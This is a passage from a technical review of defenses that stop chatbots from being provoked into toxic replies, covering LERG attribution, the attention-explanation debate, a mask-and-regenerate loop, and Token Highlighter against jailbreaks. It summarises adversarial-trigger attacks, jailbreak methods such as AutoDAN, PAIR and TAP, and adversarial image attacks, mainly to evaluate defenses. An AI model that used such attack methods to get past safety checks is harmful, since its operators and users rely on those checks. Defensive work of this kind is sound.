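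The deletion tests show a clearer difference between LERG_S and the Shapley value. Averaged over the tests, LERG_S beat it by 12.8% when the highest-scoring words were removed and by 5.1% when only those words remained. LERG_L beat LIME by 2.2% and 3.4%, respectively. Both chatbots in these tests, one of them DialoGPT, were fine-tuned on everyday conversations. Their perplexities were 12.35 and 11.83 with whole messages. Removing 60% of the words using LERG_S lowered perplexity to 11.44, apparently because some of those words had made the human reply harder to predict.

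LERG has an advantage in these tests because it chooses words by deleting them, and the tests then score it the same way. That would be a reason for caution in most uses of attribution, but here it counts somewhat in LERG's favor, since the defender is about to hide a word and wants to know what will happen. The user study is less relevant because it measures whether people can guess the reply from the words, and a chatbot may react to a word that no person would connect with its reply.

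Deleting a word also breaks the sentence. DialoGPT saw few sentences like "My neighbor is a, should I invite him over?" in training, so part of the change in probability may be a reaction to bad grammar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of editing the input and the model has been trained on, or explicitly regularized for, inputs edited in that way. LERG applied to an ordinary chatbot fails the second condition. This matters less to a defender who deletes the word than to someone studying how the model works, because the defender's chatbot will be replying to the broken sentence anyway. If the defender hides the word some other way, LERG's scores may predict the effect less well.

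More recent tests on larger models give weaker support for attribution in general. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared eight methods, not including LERG, on Llama and Mistral models with about 8 billion parameters. One of their measures hides words at random, with high-scoring words more likely to be hidden, and records how much the model's output changes. Giving words random scores produced averages of 0.779 on one model and 0.499 on the other. Attention from the last layer averaged 0.768 and 0.507, and integrated gradients averaged 0.864 and 0.499. The best method combined gradients with attention and reached 0.919 and 0.520.

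The most worrying result for a defender is that the good methods beat random scores only when the test hid more than about half of the text, because the defense starts by hiding one word. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods put the top few words in the wrong order or the models needed more context to do the task. A short message with one insult is probably an easier case, since their texts were film reviews, biographies and similar material, in which many words often support the same output.

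### Whether attention weights explain a model's output

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, on classification and question-answering tasks. They compared each word's attention weight with the effect of deleting that word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the average agreement was about 0.3 for film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either.

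Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. In one negative film review, the network put most of its attention on "waste", but they found a different set of weights that put it on "was" and gave the same prediction. They argued that both words can't be the reason, so a picture of the attention weights is a misleading explanation. Scrambling the weights at random also often made little difference to the prediction.

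Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this second experiment separated the attention weights from the rest of the network. A network learns both together, but Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one possible. When they trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention, the weights could not move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had.

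These alternative weights were also less useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed them on a simple network that processed each word separately. When predicting diabetes from hospital records, the network had an F1 score of 0.75 with the original attention weights, 0.50 with the alternative ones and 0.40 with equal weights for every word. On film reviews, the alternative weights did worse than equal ones. The original weights evidently contained some information about which words mattered.

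Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They think attention can still provide plausible explanations, but concede that their own results should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from it. A defender needs a faithful explanation, because masking a plausible word that had no effect will not change the reply. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found Jain and Wallace's experiments convincing on the weak agreement between attention and deletion, which is the comparison closest to the defender's problem.

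Serrano and Smith (2019) found in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention "noisily predicts" which parts of an input matter and that gradients often predict this better, and these findings have held up well.

The debate mostly concerned simple classifiers with a single attention mechanism, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, so it doesn't settle the question for modern chatbots. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which gives 144 weights between any two tokens, and someone has to decide how to combine them. Information also mixes between tokens as it passes through the layers, so in the upper layers, attention to the position of "muppet" may reflect information from other words.

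Research from 2025 suggests that much of the problem lies in how the attention weights are combined. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaging the weights of all the heads worked tolerably for one model and badly for another. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient, which it learns by deleting random parts of 2,000 example texts and checking which heads predicted the effect. AT2 consistently beat a gradient method and matched methods that run many deletions on every new text. Attention contains the information a defender needs, but deletion experiments were needed to find which heads to rely on.

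In 2026 researchers still describe the matter as contested, and new experiments have mostly counted against relying on raw attention. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, forced four small language models to pay more attention to punctuation and words like "the" and "of". Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24% in the models where they checked it. Predictions did not change noticeably in two of the models, possibly got worse in a third, and changed in mixed ways that roughly canceled out in the fourth. But they verified the rise only over short distances and looked for effects over longer ones, so the evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

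*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) comes closer to the defender's situation because it concerns unwanted words. The experiment instructed a model not to use a particular word and measured its attention just before it obeyed or failed. The share of attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, so it did not help predict the outcome. The paper calls attention a "routing" signal, meaning that it shows which words a model attends to but not how the model uses them.

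A defender who wants to use attention should therefore calibrate it against deletions on the chatbot being defended, as AT2 does. Simply choosing the most-attended word as the L2 token would be unreliable.

### Polite human replies and single words

Tuan and colleagues chose to test LERG on replies written by people because a chatbot's own reply is one random draw among many, and errors build up as it writes. Their tests therefore show how well LERG explains a chatbot's prediction of a given human reply in conversations about everyday topics. The defense instead uses LERG on the chatbot's own toxic reply.

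The formula works for any reply, so a defender can use it this way, but the 56% and the perplexity figures may not hold for toxic replies. Toxic replies could be easier to trace if an insult in the message leads directly to an insult in the reply. They could also be harder, because a chatbot that draws words at random will sometimes write "idiot" even when the odds are 1 in 100 whatever the user said. In that case, no word in the message caused the insult and all the scores are close to zero, but the program still returns an L2 token.

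Mehrabi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the trace works on toxic replies. Masking the L2 token prevented more of these replies than masking the trigger the attacker had planted, apparently because other words in the attacking message were sometimes more toxic than the trigger. LERG seems to have found the words that influenced DialoGPT's replies, even when the attacker had not started from those words. However, the researchers did not check the L2 tokens individually.

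Tracing only one word of the reply can also miss the trigger, because LERG holds the earlier part of the reply fixed when it scores each word. Suppose the chatbot writes "He is a complete idiot." The user's insult may have raised the probability of "complete" from 0.01 to 0.30. Once the chatbot has written "complete", it may continue with "idiot" half the time whether or not the insult is in the message. The insult then scores ln 30, or 3.40, for "complete" and zero for "idiot".

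*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) suggests that such indirect influence is common. Its method traces influence from the prompt through the text the model has already generated, instead of linking each output directly to the prompt. It outperformed direct attribution in all 40 comparisons across two sets of questions, by 11% on average, and the average gain on mathematics problems was 16%. These tasks involved long chains of reasoning, so the gain would presumably be smaller for a one-line insult.

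LERG can partly solve this problem with little extra computation because it already produces scores for every word in the reply. A defender could add up each message word's scores from the start of the reply through the L1 token. In the example, this would give the insult its 3.40. But the sum also credits words that made the harmless part of the reply more likely, such as the word that indicated the subject was a "he".

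Meaning can also be spread over several words in the message. Tuan and colleagues give an example where LERG linked "carry" to bags and suitcases, though the whole phrase "carry-on luggage" would have been a better answer. They got similar results when they scored phrases instead of tokens, but kept tokens because the natural unit of a conversation is hard to define. LERG did find some links that don't depend on matching words, such as between a polite "would like" in the message and "thanks" in the reply, so it may also help with triggers that provoke an insult without containing one.

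The search also covers only the user's latest message. If the provocation came two turns earlier, the highest-scoring word in the latest message will be the wrong one to mask.

### The cost of a trace

Tuan and colleagues used 1,000 altered versions of each message. Running the chatbot once on a version gives the probabilities of all the words in the reply, so tracing ten reply words takes no more runs than tracing one. A thousand runs still takes much more computation than a gradient, which needs one run forward and one backward. But the runs are independent, so a defender can do many at once, and the computation is modest for a model as small as DialoGPT on one-sentence messages.

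A thousand runs per trace would be hard to justify for a large language model with a long conversation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 deletions per text for the methods they compared with AT2. AT2 needs the equivalent of about 64,000 runs to learn its coefficients, after which each trace takes less than half the time of a single run. It would therefore take less total computation than a method using 1,000 runs per trace after about 64 flagged replies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries, question answering and reasoning, but not on toxic dialogue.

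LERG works without access to the chatbot's internals, but it needs the probability of a particular reply to an altered message, and many commercial chatbots return only text. The defender could instead trace the reply using an open model as a proxy, as Mehrabi and colleagues suggest. Their evidence that the defense transfers comes from changing the toxicity classifier and the attacks. They did not trace one chatbot's replies with another, so it is unclear how often a proxy would identify the right word. The attack string that Wallace and colleagues optimized on the smallest GPT-2 worked almost as well on a larger version, which suggests that closely related models share triggers. But a proxy with different training data could easily react to different words.

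The alternative is to send the hidden chatbot altered messages and count the toxic replies. If one version drew toxic replies 40% of the time, an estimate from 50 replies would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is enough to tell 40% from 2%, but deleting each word of a 12-word message in turn would take 600 replies. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, 2024) describes a more efficient approach called MExGen, which adapts LIME and the Shapley value for long inputs, text outputs and models that take a lot of compute to run. In tests on summaries and question answering, its explanations were more faithful than those from the available alternatives, including the language model's own explanations.

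## Masking the trigger and generating a new reply

Once the defender has traced "idiot" back to "muppet", the remaining steps are to hide "muppet", generate a new reply and check it.

### The full loop

The loop needs the earlier conversation *h*, the user's latest message *x*, the chatbot, and a toxicity classifier with a threshold.

1. Start with an empty set of masked tokens, *M*.
2. Generate a reply *y* from *h* and *x*.
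3. Run the classifier on *y*. If the score is below the threshold, send *y* to the user and stop.
4. Find the L1 token, which is the token in *y* with the highest integrated-gradients score.
5. Find the L2 token, which is the token in *x* but outside *M* with the highest LERG score for the L1 token.
6. Add the L2 token to *M*.
7. Generate a new *y* from *h* and *x*, hiding every token in *M*.
8. Go back to step 3.

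Each round runs both attribution methods again, because the new reply may contain a different insult with a different cause. The masks accumulate, so the chatbot receives less of the message each time.

The defense can often recover from a wrong L2 token. Tuan and colleagues warn that people should use LERG's explanations as a reference and not rely on them fully, but here step 3 checks the result. If the classifier recognizes the next insult, the wrong token only adds a round and masks a harmless word in the user's message.

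The loop might never end. If the provocation came in an earlier turn, the defender could hide the entire latest message and still get an insult. Mehrabi and colleagues describe no limit on the number of rounds, but a real system would need one, along with a fallback such as a stock sentence. It would also need a rule for later turns. The chatbot's next reply depends on the whole conversation, so "muppet" could provoke an insult one turn later unless the defender keeps it hidden.

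### Ways to hide a token

Mehrabi and colleagues don't specify how they mask a token. The simplest way is to delete it, as LERG does when it tests words.

A defender could instead replace the word with a placeholder. Some language models have a special token for this, but DialoGPT does not, so the placeholder would have to be an ordinary word such as "something".

It is also possible to leave the word in the text and block the chatbot's attention to it. At each position *i*, an attention head computes a score *s<sub>ij</sub>* for every token *j* it can see and converts the scores into weights:

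$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Setting the masked token's score to minus infinity makes its weight exactly zero, and the other weights grow so that the total is still one. If "muppet" had 20% of the weight, every other token's weight rises by a quarter. The defender has to apply the mask in every layer and for every later position, including the rest of the user's message. Otherwise the words after "muppet" could still carry information about it to the reply.

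One published example hints at what input DialoGPT received after the trigger was masked. In a conversation about cats, the attacker sent a three-word phrase ending in "disapproval", and the chatbot answered "I hate cats". After the repair it answered "You mean of envy?", as though the phrase were missing its last word. Either deleting that word or blocking attention to it could have produced this reply.

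A later method, *CMD* (2023), replaces the offending words instead of leaving them masked. It builds training examples in which a model finds the toxic part of a text, masks it, fills in something milder and then continues from the cleaned version. One example changes "idiots always misunderstand this point" to "people always misunderstand this point", which keeps the grammar and most of the meaning. Another removes a crude idiom about something hitting the fan and leaves a sentence about "the fan insects". Rewriting can therefore also damage a message, and the damage is harder to notice because the result looks more like a normal sentence.

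### When one mask is not enough

The two words in the message that calls the neighbor both a muppet and a clown could instead be fully redundant. The chatbot would then write "idiot" with probability 0.40 if the message contains either word or both, and 0.01 if it contains neither. LERG_S would still give each word a score of 1.84, half of ln 40.

After the defender masks "muppet", the probability of "idiot" is still 0.40. If the chatbot insults the neighbor again, the next round runs LERG on a message where only "clown" can still trigger the insult. The score for "clown" is now ln 40, or 3.69, and masking it lowers the probability to 0.01.

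Redundant words also lower each other's importance scores. Each would score at most 1.23 if there were three, and at most 0.92 if there were four. With four insults, a harmless word with a modest effect, such as "neighbor", which scored 1.04 in the earlier example, could outrank them all, and the defender would hide it first. The same problem arises if the user repeats an insult, or if the chatbot splits a rare insult into several tokens and the defender hides only one of them.

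The loop can also stop too early. Even with "clown" still visible, a chatbot that draws its words at random would give a harmless reply 60% of the time, and the classifier would miss some of the insults. Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot's new reply is toxic and *r* the share of toxic replies that the classifier catches. If the classifier never flags a harmless reply, the share of accepted replies that are toxic is

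$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}$$

Toxic-bert's recall on Si and colleagues' sentences was 0.65. If the probability *p* that the new reply is toxic is 0.40, the classifier accepts the reply 74% of the time. In those cases, the loop would stop before masking "clown", and the log would record a successful repair after one mask. Of the accepted replies, 19% would be toxic, compared with about 0.4% if the defender had masked both words, which would lower *p* to 0.01.

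### Results against the automatic attacks

Mehrabi and colleagues tested the defense on the same 100 conversations they had used to measure the attacks. Defense effectiveness is the percentage drop in toxic replies when the defense is on. The results here use Toxic-bert to classify replies as toxic. They compared the defense with trigger masking, which hides the words the attacker actually planted. A real defender wouldn't know those words, so they intended this as an idealized comparison.

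| Attack | Attribution defense | Tokens it had to mask | Masking the planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTSC-1 | 100% | 1 | 75% |
| UTSC-2 | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| UTSC-3 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| UAT | 100% | 1 | 71% |
| UAT-LM | 100% | 1 in almost 90% of cases, otherwise up to 3 | 77% |

The defense also scored 100% when the UTSC attacker used other classifiers, or combinations of them, to choose its messages. The non sequitur defense, which replaces a toxic reply with a stock sentence, scored 100% too.

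A defender who knows the trigger does worse than one who has to guess because the rest of the attacker's message can be ruder than the trigger. In the UTSC attacks, DialoGPT writes that text after a one-token trigger. If the trigger is "silly" and the finished message is "silly muppet", masking "silly" leaves the more provocative word in place, while LERG can pick "muppet" instead. Mehrabi and colleagues give the same explanation.

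The attacker's way of choosing triggers adds to the mismatch. UAT looks for words that make toxic text likely in any conversation. The defender looks for the word that led to one insult in one reply, which will often be a different word.

For UAT, masking one token of the six-token trigger removed 71% of the toxic replies, the same as masking all six, so the other five evidently contributed nothing that masking could remove. For UAT-LM, masking one token removed 55% and masking all six removed 77%. The effect of the UAT-LM triggers seems to be spread over several tokens, which fits with UAT-LM being the only attack that sometimes needed more than one mask.

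Trigger masking was limited to one attempt, while the attribution defense could continue until Toxic-bert no longer flagged the reply as toxic. This difference hardly affects the comparison because one mask was nearly always enough. On these attacks, using attribution to choose which word to mask seems to work better than masking the trigger.

### How many replies the defense repaired

The 100% figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the loop stops only when Toxic-bert accepts a reply, and Toxic-bert is also used to measure whether the defense worked. Any method that keeps changing the reply until Toxic-bert accepts it will score 100% if it finishes. The more informative result is that one mask was usually enough, which the loop doesn't guarantee.

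That result rests on very few replies. Mehrabi and colleagues publish only percentages, but these narrow down the possible counts. A chart of Toxic-bert's classifications by type of opening sentence has a scale that ends at 12%, which suggests that Toxic-bert flagged no more than about 13 of the 100 replies for any attack. The UAT-LM figures of 77% and 55% must be fractions of the same number of replies, and with 13 or fewer, only 7 of 9 and 5 of 9 fit (77.8% and 55.6%, with the decimals cut off). Eight of nine would also fit "almost 90%", in which case only one UAT-LM reply needed more than one mask.

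By the same reasoning, UAT's 71% was probably 5 of 7. The 75% for UTSC-1 means it had 4, 8 or 12 toxic replies. The researchers later showed human raters 27 conversations for each defense, which would match the total for all five attacks if UTSC-1 had eight toxic replies, UTSC-2 two and UTSC-3 one. These counts are guesses, though they are consistent with each other. If they are right, trigger masking repaired 19 of 27 replies and attribution repaired 26 with a single mask.

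When a method repairs all *n* of the replies it is tried on, the data are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Replies repaired, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 27 | 11% |

Even if each attack had produced 20 toxic replies, about the number human raters saw, the true failure rate could still be 14% despite a perfect score. With seven replies, one mask might fail a third of the time and still score perfectly. For UTSC-3, the 100% and 0% figures may both be based on the same single reply.

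The counts also suggest that the gate missed many toxic replies. Human raters judged about 20 of the 100 replies toxic for each of UAT, UAT-LM and UTSC-1. Toxic-bert probably flagged only seven to nine of them, so the defense would have missed more than half. Even if Toxic-bert flagged 13 and was right every time, about a third of the toxic replies would have reached the user unchanged.

Some of the replies the defense did repair were unfriendly, but few people would call them toxic. "I hate cats" appears in two of the published examples, once after a UTSC-1 message and once after a UTSC-3 message, and Toxic-bert must have flagged it for the defense to run.

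### Results with other classifiers and other attacks

Perspective API and the Safety classifier were not part of the loop, so their results are a better test of the defense. Both classified fewer replies as toxic after the defense, for every attack. But the chart of these results only goes up to 70%, so even the best result was well below 100%.

The defense could fall short on these classifiers in two ways. Toxic-bert may not flag a reply that Perspective API scores as toxic, so the loop doesn't start. Or the loop may run and produce a new reply that passes Toxic-bert but that Perspective API still scores as toxic. A more sensitive detector would address the first problem, while the second calls for better masking or regeneration. Mehrabi and colleagues don't separate the two.

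They also attacked DialoGPT by hand, starting each conversation themselves instead of using a prepared opening sentence. One pass of the defense removed 70% of the toxic replies they provoked. But only 10% of their attempts had succeeded, and they don't say how many they made. If they made 100, ten succeeded and the defense repaired seven of those replies, so the true rate could be from about 35% to 93%. The figure is still useful because people wrote the messages and it shows one mask failing fairly often.

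The largest test used no conversations at all. GPT-2 wrote a continuation for each of the 100,000 sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts. The defense treated each opening as the user's message and ran for one pass. This is how far toxic continuations fell:

| Classifier | Fall in toxic continuations after one pass |
|---|---|
| Toxic-bert | 81% |
| Perspective API | 31% |
| Safety classifier | 23% |

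Before the defense, each classifier flagged fewer than 10,000 of the 100,000 continuations. That is probably still thousands of toxic texts, enough to keep the effect of chance small.

The 81% is the best available estimate of how often masking one word produces a reply that Toxic-bert classifies as non-toxic. A method with that success rate would repair all seven UAT replies about 23% of the time, so the perfect score on UAT is unremarkable. If the inferred counts are right, it would repair all 18 replies from the four attacks that needed only one mask about 2% of the time, so attacked conversations are probably somewhat easier to repair than these openings. This may be because the attacking messages were short and often contained one obviously rude word.

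The gap between 81% and 31% shows how much the results depend on the gate. If the repairs passed Perspective API as often as they passed Toxic-bert, the loop must have started on only about 38% of the continuations that Perspective API classified as toxic (0.31 divided by 0.81). For the Safety classifier, the figure would be 28%. If the loop started more often than that, the repairs must have passed these classifiers less often than they passed Toxic-bert.

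Some of the toxicity that the other classifiers still found may not have been real. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had people rate the output of language models after various detoxification methods. Raters judged that the methods reduced toxicity, but after the strongest ones, they often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained. A 31% reduction is far from strong, so this probably explains only a small part of the gap.

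One of the GPT-2 examples shows another drawback. The opening described criticism of how the military was handling something, and the original continuation mentioned allegations of sexual abuse of civilians. The defended version was about protecting oil-rich territory. The original was grim, but it reported an accusation and insulted nobody. The defense removed that subject, which counts as a success when measured by the drop in Toxic-bert's count.

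Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of any of these results. The conversation figures come from a single run on one set of 100 conversations.

### Generating again without a mask

If a chatbot draws its words at random, the defender could skip both attribution methods and ask for another reply. In the example with two insults, where the chatbot writes "idiot" 40% of the time, four replies would all contain it only 2.6% of the time. Mehrabi and colleagues don't report a comparison between masking and asking again, so it isn't clear how much of their success comes from the masks rather than from generating a second reply.

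Welbl and colleagues tested almost exactly this on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Their filter drew up to four continuations of each opening and returned the first that scored below 0.01 on a toxicity classifier. If none did, it returned the one with the lowest score. They judged the results with Perspective API, having deliberately built the filter around a different classifier. For each opening they collected 25 continuations and checked whether at least one was toxic:

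| Openings | No filter | Up to four draws |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 87% | 31% |
| Non-toxic | 44% | 5% |

These are large improvements according to a classifier that the filter never used, and the method needs no attribution. They can't be compared directly with the 31% fall that Perspective API recorded for GPT-2, because the model and the measure were different and the filter had up to four attempts. The threshold of 0.01 probably also matters a lot, since it rejects anything slightly suspicious, whereas Mehrabi's team used Toxic-bert's default. A defender could use a stricter threshold in the attribution loop too, but it would then replace many more harmless replies.

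Some evidence suggests that the masks matter. Trigger masking also changed the message and generated a new reply, yet it left roughly a quarter of the toxic replies unrepaired for UTSC-1, UAT and UAT-LM. If any new reply were enough, it should have repaired more. DialoGPT also gave the same answer, "I hate cats", to two different attacking messages, so its replies may not have varied much. Without some randomness, generating again from the same message would return the same toxic reply.

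The choice of word makes a difference too, at least in ordinary conversation. The code repository for *LERG* reports that removing a tenth of a message's tokens raises the perplexity of a human reply by a factor of 1.20 if LERG_S chooses the tokens and 1.07 if they are random. These factors apply to each token of the reply, so they compound. A ten-token reply becomes about a sixth as likely when LERG_S chooses the tokens to remove, and about half as likely when they are random. Hiding even a random word therefore disturbs the reply a good deal, so an experiment that masked a random word would show how much of the defense's success is due to attribution.

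A defender could also find the right word by brute force, hiding each word in turn, generating a reply each time, and keeping one that the classifier accepts. A 12-word message requires 12 extra replies, which should take less computation than the thousand altered messages that Tuan and colleagues used for each trace. However, choosing among 12 replies gives the classifier 12 chances to make a mistake.

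Drawing again has the same weakness. A strong trigger keeps producing insults, and each new draw is another chance for one to slip past the classifier. By the formula above, when the chatbot is toxic 40% of the time, 19% of the replies that Toxic-bert accepts would be toxic, however many draws it takes to get one accepted. Masking the right word should help most here, because it reduces the number of insults that reach the classifier. For a weak trigger that produces an insult one time in twenty, fewer than 2% of accepted replies would be toxic even without masking, so drawing again would do nearly as well as masking while leaving the user's message intact.

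## Finding trigger words before a reply is written

The two-stage defense can't start until the chatbot has written something toxic. If a defender could find the trigger first, there would be no toxic draft to throw away, and users could read each word as the chatbot produced it. But attribution requires an output to explain, and none exists before the chatbot replies. The defender therefore has to choose a stand-in for the output that the model can compute from the message right away and that is sensitive to trigger words.

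Researchers have developed several such methods since 2024, though not for toxic small talk. Some defend against jailbreaks, which are messages that get a large language model to help with something it would normally refuse, such as fraud. Others defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document or image so that the model obeys the attacker instead of the user.

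AttDef, which Li and colleagues published in 2023, is an earlier, related defense. It protects text classifiers that an attacker has sabotaged during training so that a planted word forces the label the attacker wants. AttDef scores how much each word contributed to the label, masks the high-scoring words and classifies the text again. It needs no stand-in for the output because a classifier produces its whole output in one step, so the defender can score the words against it directly. A chatbot produces its reply over many steps, and an insult may not appear until late in the reply.

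### A fixed sentence as the stand-in

Successful jailbreaks often make a model begin by agreeing, with words like "Sure, here's". Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, build a defense on this pattern. Their stand-in is the sentence "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The model doesn't write this sentence. The defender attaches it to the user's message and has the model compute how probable it would be as a reply. If the message's *n* tokens have embeddings *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>*, and *y* is the agreeing sentence, the affirmation loss is

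$$L(x_{1:n}) = -\log P(y \mid x_{1:n})$$

The loss is low when agreement is likely. Each token then gets a score for how sharply this quantity responds to small changes in the token's embedding:

$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i) = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n}) \big\rVert_2$$

The double bars stand for the length of the gradient vector. The defender selects a share α of the tokens, those with the highest scores, and multiplies their embeddings by a number β between 0 and 1:

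$$x'_i = \begin{cases} \beta\, x_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is selected} \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The defender shrinks a fraction α of the message's token embeddings to β times their original size, and the chatbot replies to the altered embeddings. Hu and colleagues call this soft removal. With α at 0.25 and β at 0.3, the defender shrinks five of the embeddings in a 20-token message to 30% of their size.

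Token Highlighter scores every message by running the model once forward and once backward, which together take about as much computation as three forward runs. LERG uses about a thousand runs, but only when the gate flags a reply. On this rough count, Token Highlighter uses less computation if the gate would flag more than about three replies in a thousand.

The effect of soft removal is not proportional to β. Llama-type models rescale each token's vector to a standard size before every attention step, which largely cancels the shrinking in the first layer. But each layer adds its output to the vector as it was before rescaling, so if the embedding is small, later layers receive less of the word itself and more of what the model has gathered from the surrounding words. Setting β = 0 still leaves an empty position in the message, although Hu and colleagues equate it with deleting the token.

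The score also ignores direction. To a first approximation, shrinking token *i* changes the log probability of the agreeing sentence by

$$-(1-\beta)\; x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n})$$

A word that makes the model more likely to refuse can also have a long gradient, and shrinking it would make a harmful answer more likely. The signed product, which can be positive or negative, would distinguish these words from words that encourage a harmful answer, at least for mild shrinking, but Hu and colleagues don't compare the product with the gradient's length.

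### Results against jailbreaks

Hu and colleagues disguised 100 harmful requests with six jailbreak attacks and used a safety classifier, LLaMA-Guard-2, to judge the replies. To test whether the defense made answers to ordinary requests worse, they also ran the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the defended model wins. The figures below are for Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA-2, and come from the paper's extended version, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024).

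| Defense | Average attack success | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.730 | 0.772 |
| Token Highlighter (α = 0.25, β = 0.3) | 0.142 | 0.698 |
| Soft removal of random tokens | 0.550 | 0.743 |
| Gradient Cuff, which rejects suspicious messages | 0.408 | 0.738 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.585 | 0.705 |
| Semantic Smoothing, which summarizes the message | 0.132 | 0.301 |

The text of both versions gives Gradient Cuff's average as 0.243, but its rates on the six attacks average 0.408. Token Highlighter does better than either figure. Semantic Smoothing stopped slightly more attacks than Token Highlighter but harmed ordinary answers much more.

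Mehrabi and colleagues' experiments lack a control like the test with random tokens. Shrinking random tokens lowered attack success by 0.180, and shrinking tokens chosen by gradient lowered it by 0.588, so nearly a third of the benefit came from disturbing the message, regardless of which tokens were shrunk. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which is harder to jailbreak, shrinking random tokens worked almost as well, lowering attack success from 0.115 to 0.030, compared with 0.018 for Token Highlighter.

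Shrinking random tokens left the win rate almost unchanged, and Hu and colleagues suggest that α and β may matter more for utility than which tokens the defender shrinks. The Vicuna figures only partly support this. Shrinking random tokens lowered the win rate by 2.9 percentage points and shrinking the chosen ones lowered it by 7.4, which is about the smallest difference that 805 instructions can distinguish from chance. A larger drop for the chosen tokens would make sense, since a token with a large effect on whether the model agrees to help probably also affects how it helps.

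Success rates varied widely between attacks. The rate fell to 0.01 for AutoDAN, which evolves a prompt automatically, and to zero for an attack that fills the prompt with fake dialogues. It was 0.27 for PAIR and 0.38 for TAP, which use a second language model to rewrite the request in fluent prose. Of these attacks, the fluent ones are most like what an ordinary chatbot user would type, so the average probably overstates how well soft removal would work in conversation.

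The result also depends heavily on β, which the researchers set separately for each model. The next table shows the effect of lowering β on Vicuna, with α fixed at 0.25. The last two columns are for soft removal combined with Self Reminder, a defense that adds text to the prompt telling the model to answer responsibly.

| β | Attack success | Win rate | Attack success with Self Reminder | Win rate with Self Reminder |
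|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinking | 0.730 | 0.772 | 0.427 | 0.684 |
| 0.5 | 0.597 | 0.772 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| 0.4 | 0.463 | 0.751 | 0.248 | 0.599 |
| 0.3 | 0.142 | 0.698 | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| 0.2 | not reported | not reported | 0.015 | 0.328 |

Most of the protection appears as β falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Setting β slightly too high would let through three times as many attacks, so it needs careful tuning for each model. Shrinking tokens further works better than shrinking more of them. With α at 0.75 and β at 0.4, attack success was 0.210 and the win rate was 0.691, both slightly worse than with a quarter of the tokens at 0.3.

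The agreeing sentence needs much less tuning. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with another sentence or just the words "Here is", attack success on Vicuna stayed between 0.142 and 0.145. The method seems to detect a general readiness to comply, which many sentences can express.

In the examples shown, when a message contained a gibberish string optimized to jailbreak the model, the highest-scoring tokens were all inside that string. In ordinary questions, they were words and punctuation that mark a question or request, such as "How", "Please" and "?". Token Highlighter has no gate to exempt harmless messages, so it shrinks a quarter of the tokens in every message. Shrinking a word like "Please" does little harm, which may be why the win rate holds up fairly well.

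### When both replies start with the same word

Instead of choosing a sentence, a defender could use the first token that the model is about to produce. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, show why this can fail. They study models that accept both images and text, and attackers who alter an image's pixels to make the model produce text they choose. These models turn an image into a series of tokens, much like words. The researchers masked a small window of these tokens and slid it across the image. Most positions didn't affect the attack, but a few narrow ones stopped it. A defender therefore needs to find and mask only the right few tokens.

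Suppose a chatbot would begin with "I" whether it goes on to write "I think you'd get along" or "I think he's an idiot." The user's insult has a large effect on the reply but almost none on its first word. The mathematics shows how completely the signal can disappear. A model gives each possible token τ a raw score *z*<sub>τ</sub> and converts the scores into probabilities π(τ). For the token embedding *e<sub>j</sub>*, the gradient is

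$$\nabla_{e_j} \log \pi(\tau) = \nabla_{e_j} z_\tau - \sum_{\tau'} \pi(\tau')\, \nabla_{e_j} z_{\tau'}$$

If the model is nearly certain to begin its reply with τ, π(τ) is close to 1 and the sum is close to the gradient of its first term. The difference is therefore close to zero for every input token. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the attack changes the embeddings only slightly, the gradient for a shared first token is nearly the same as without the attack.

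Their method, Gradient Token Masking, uses the vector **h**<sub>1</sub> in the model's last layer, from which the model is about to predict the first token. The score of each image token is how sharply the length of this vector responds to a change in the token:

$$s_j = \Big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert \mathbf{h}_1 \rVert_2 \Big\rVert_2$$

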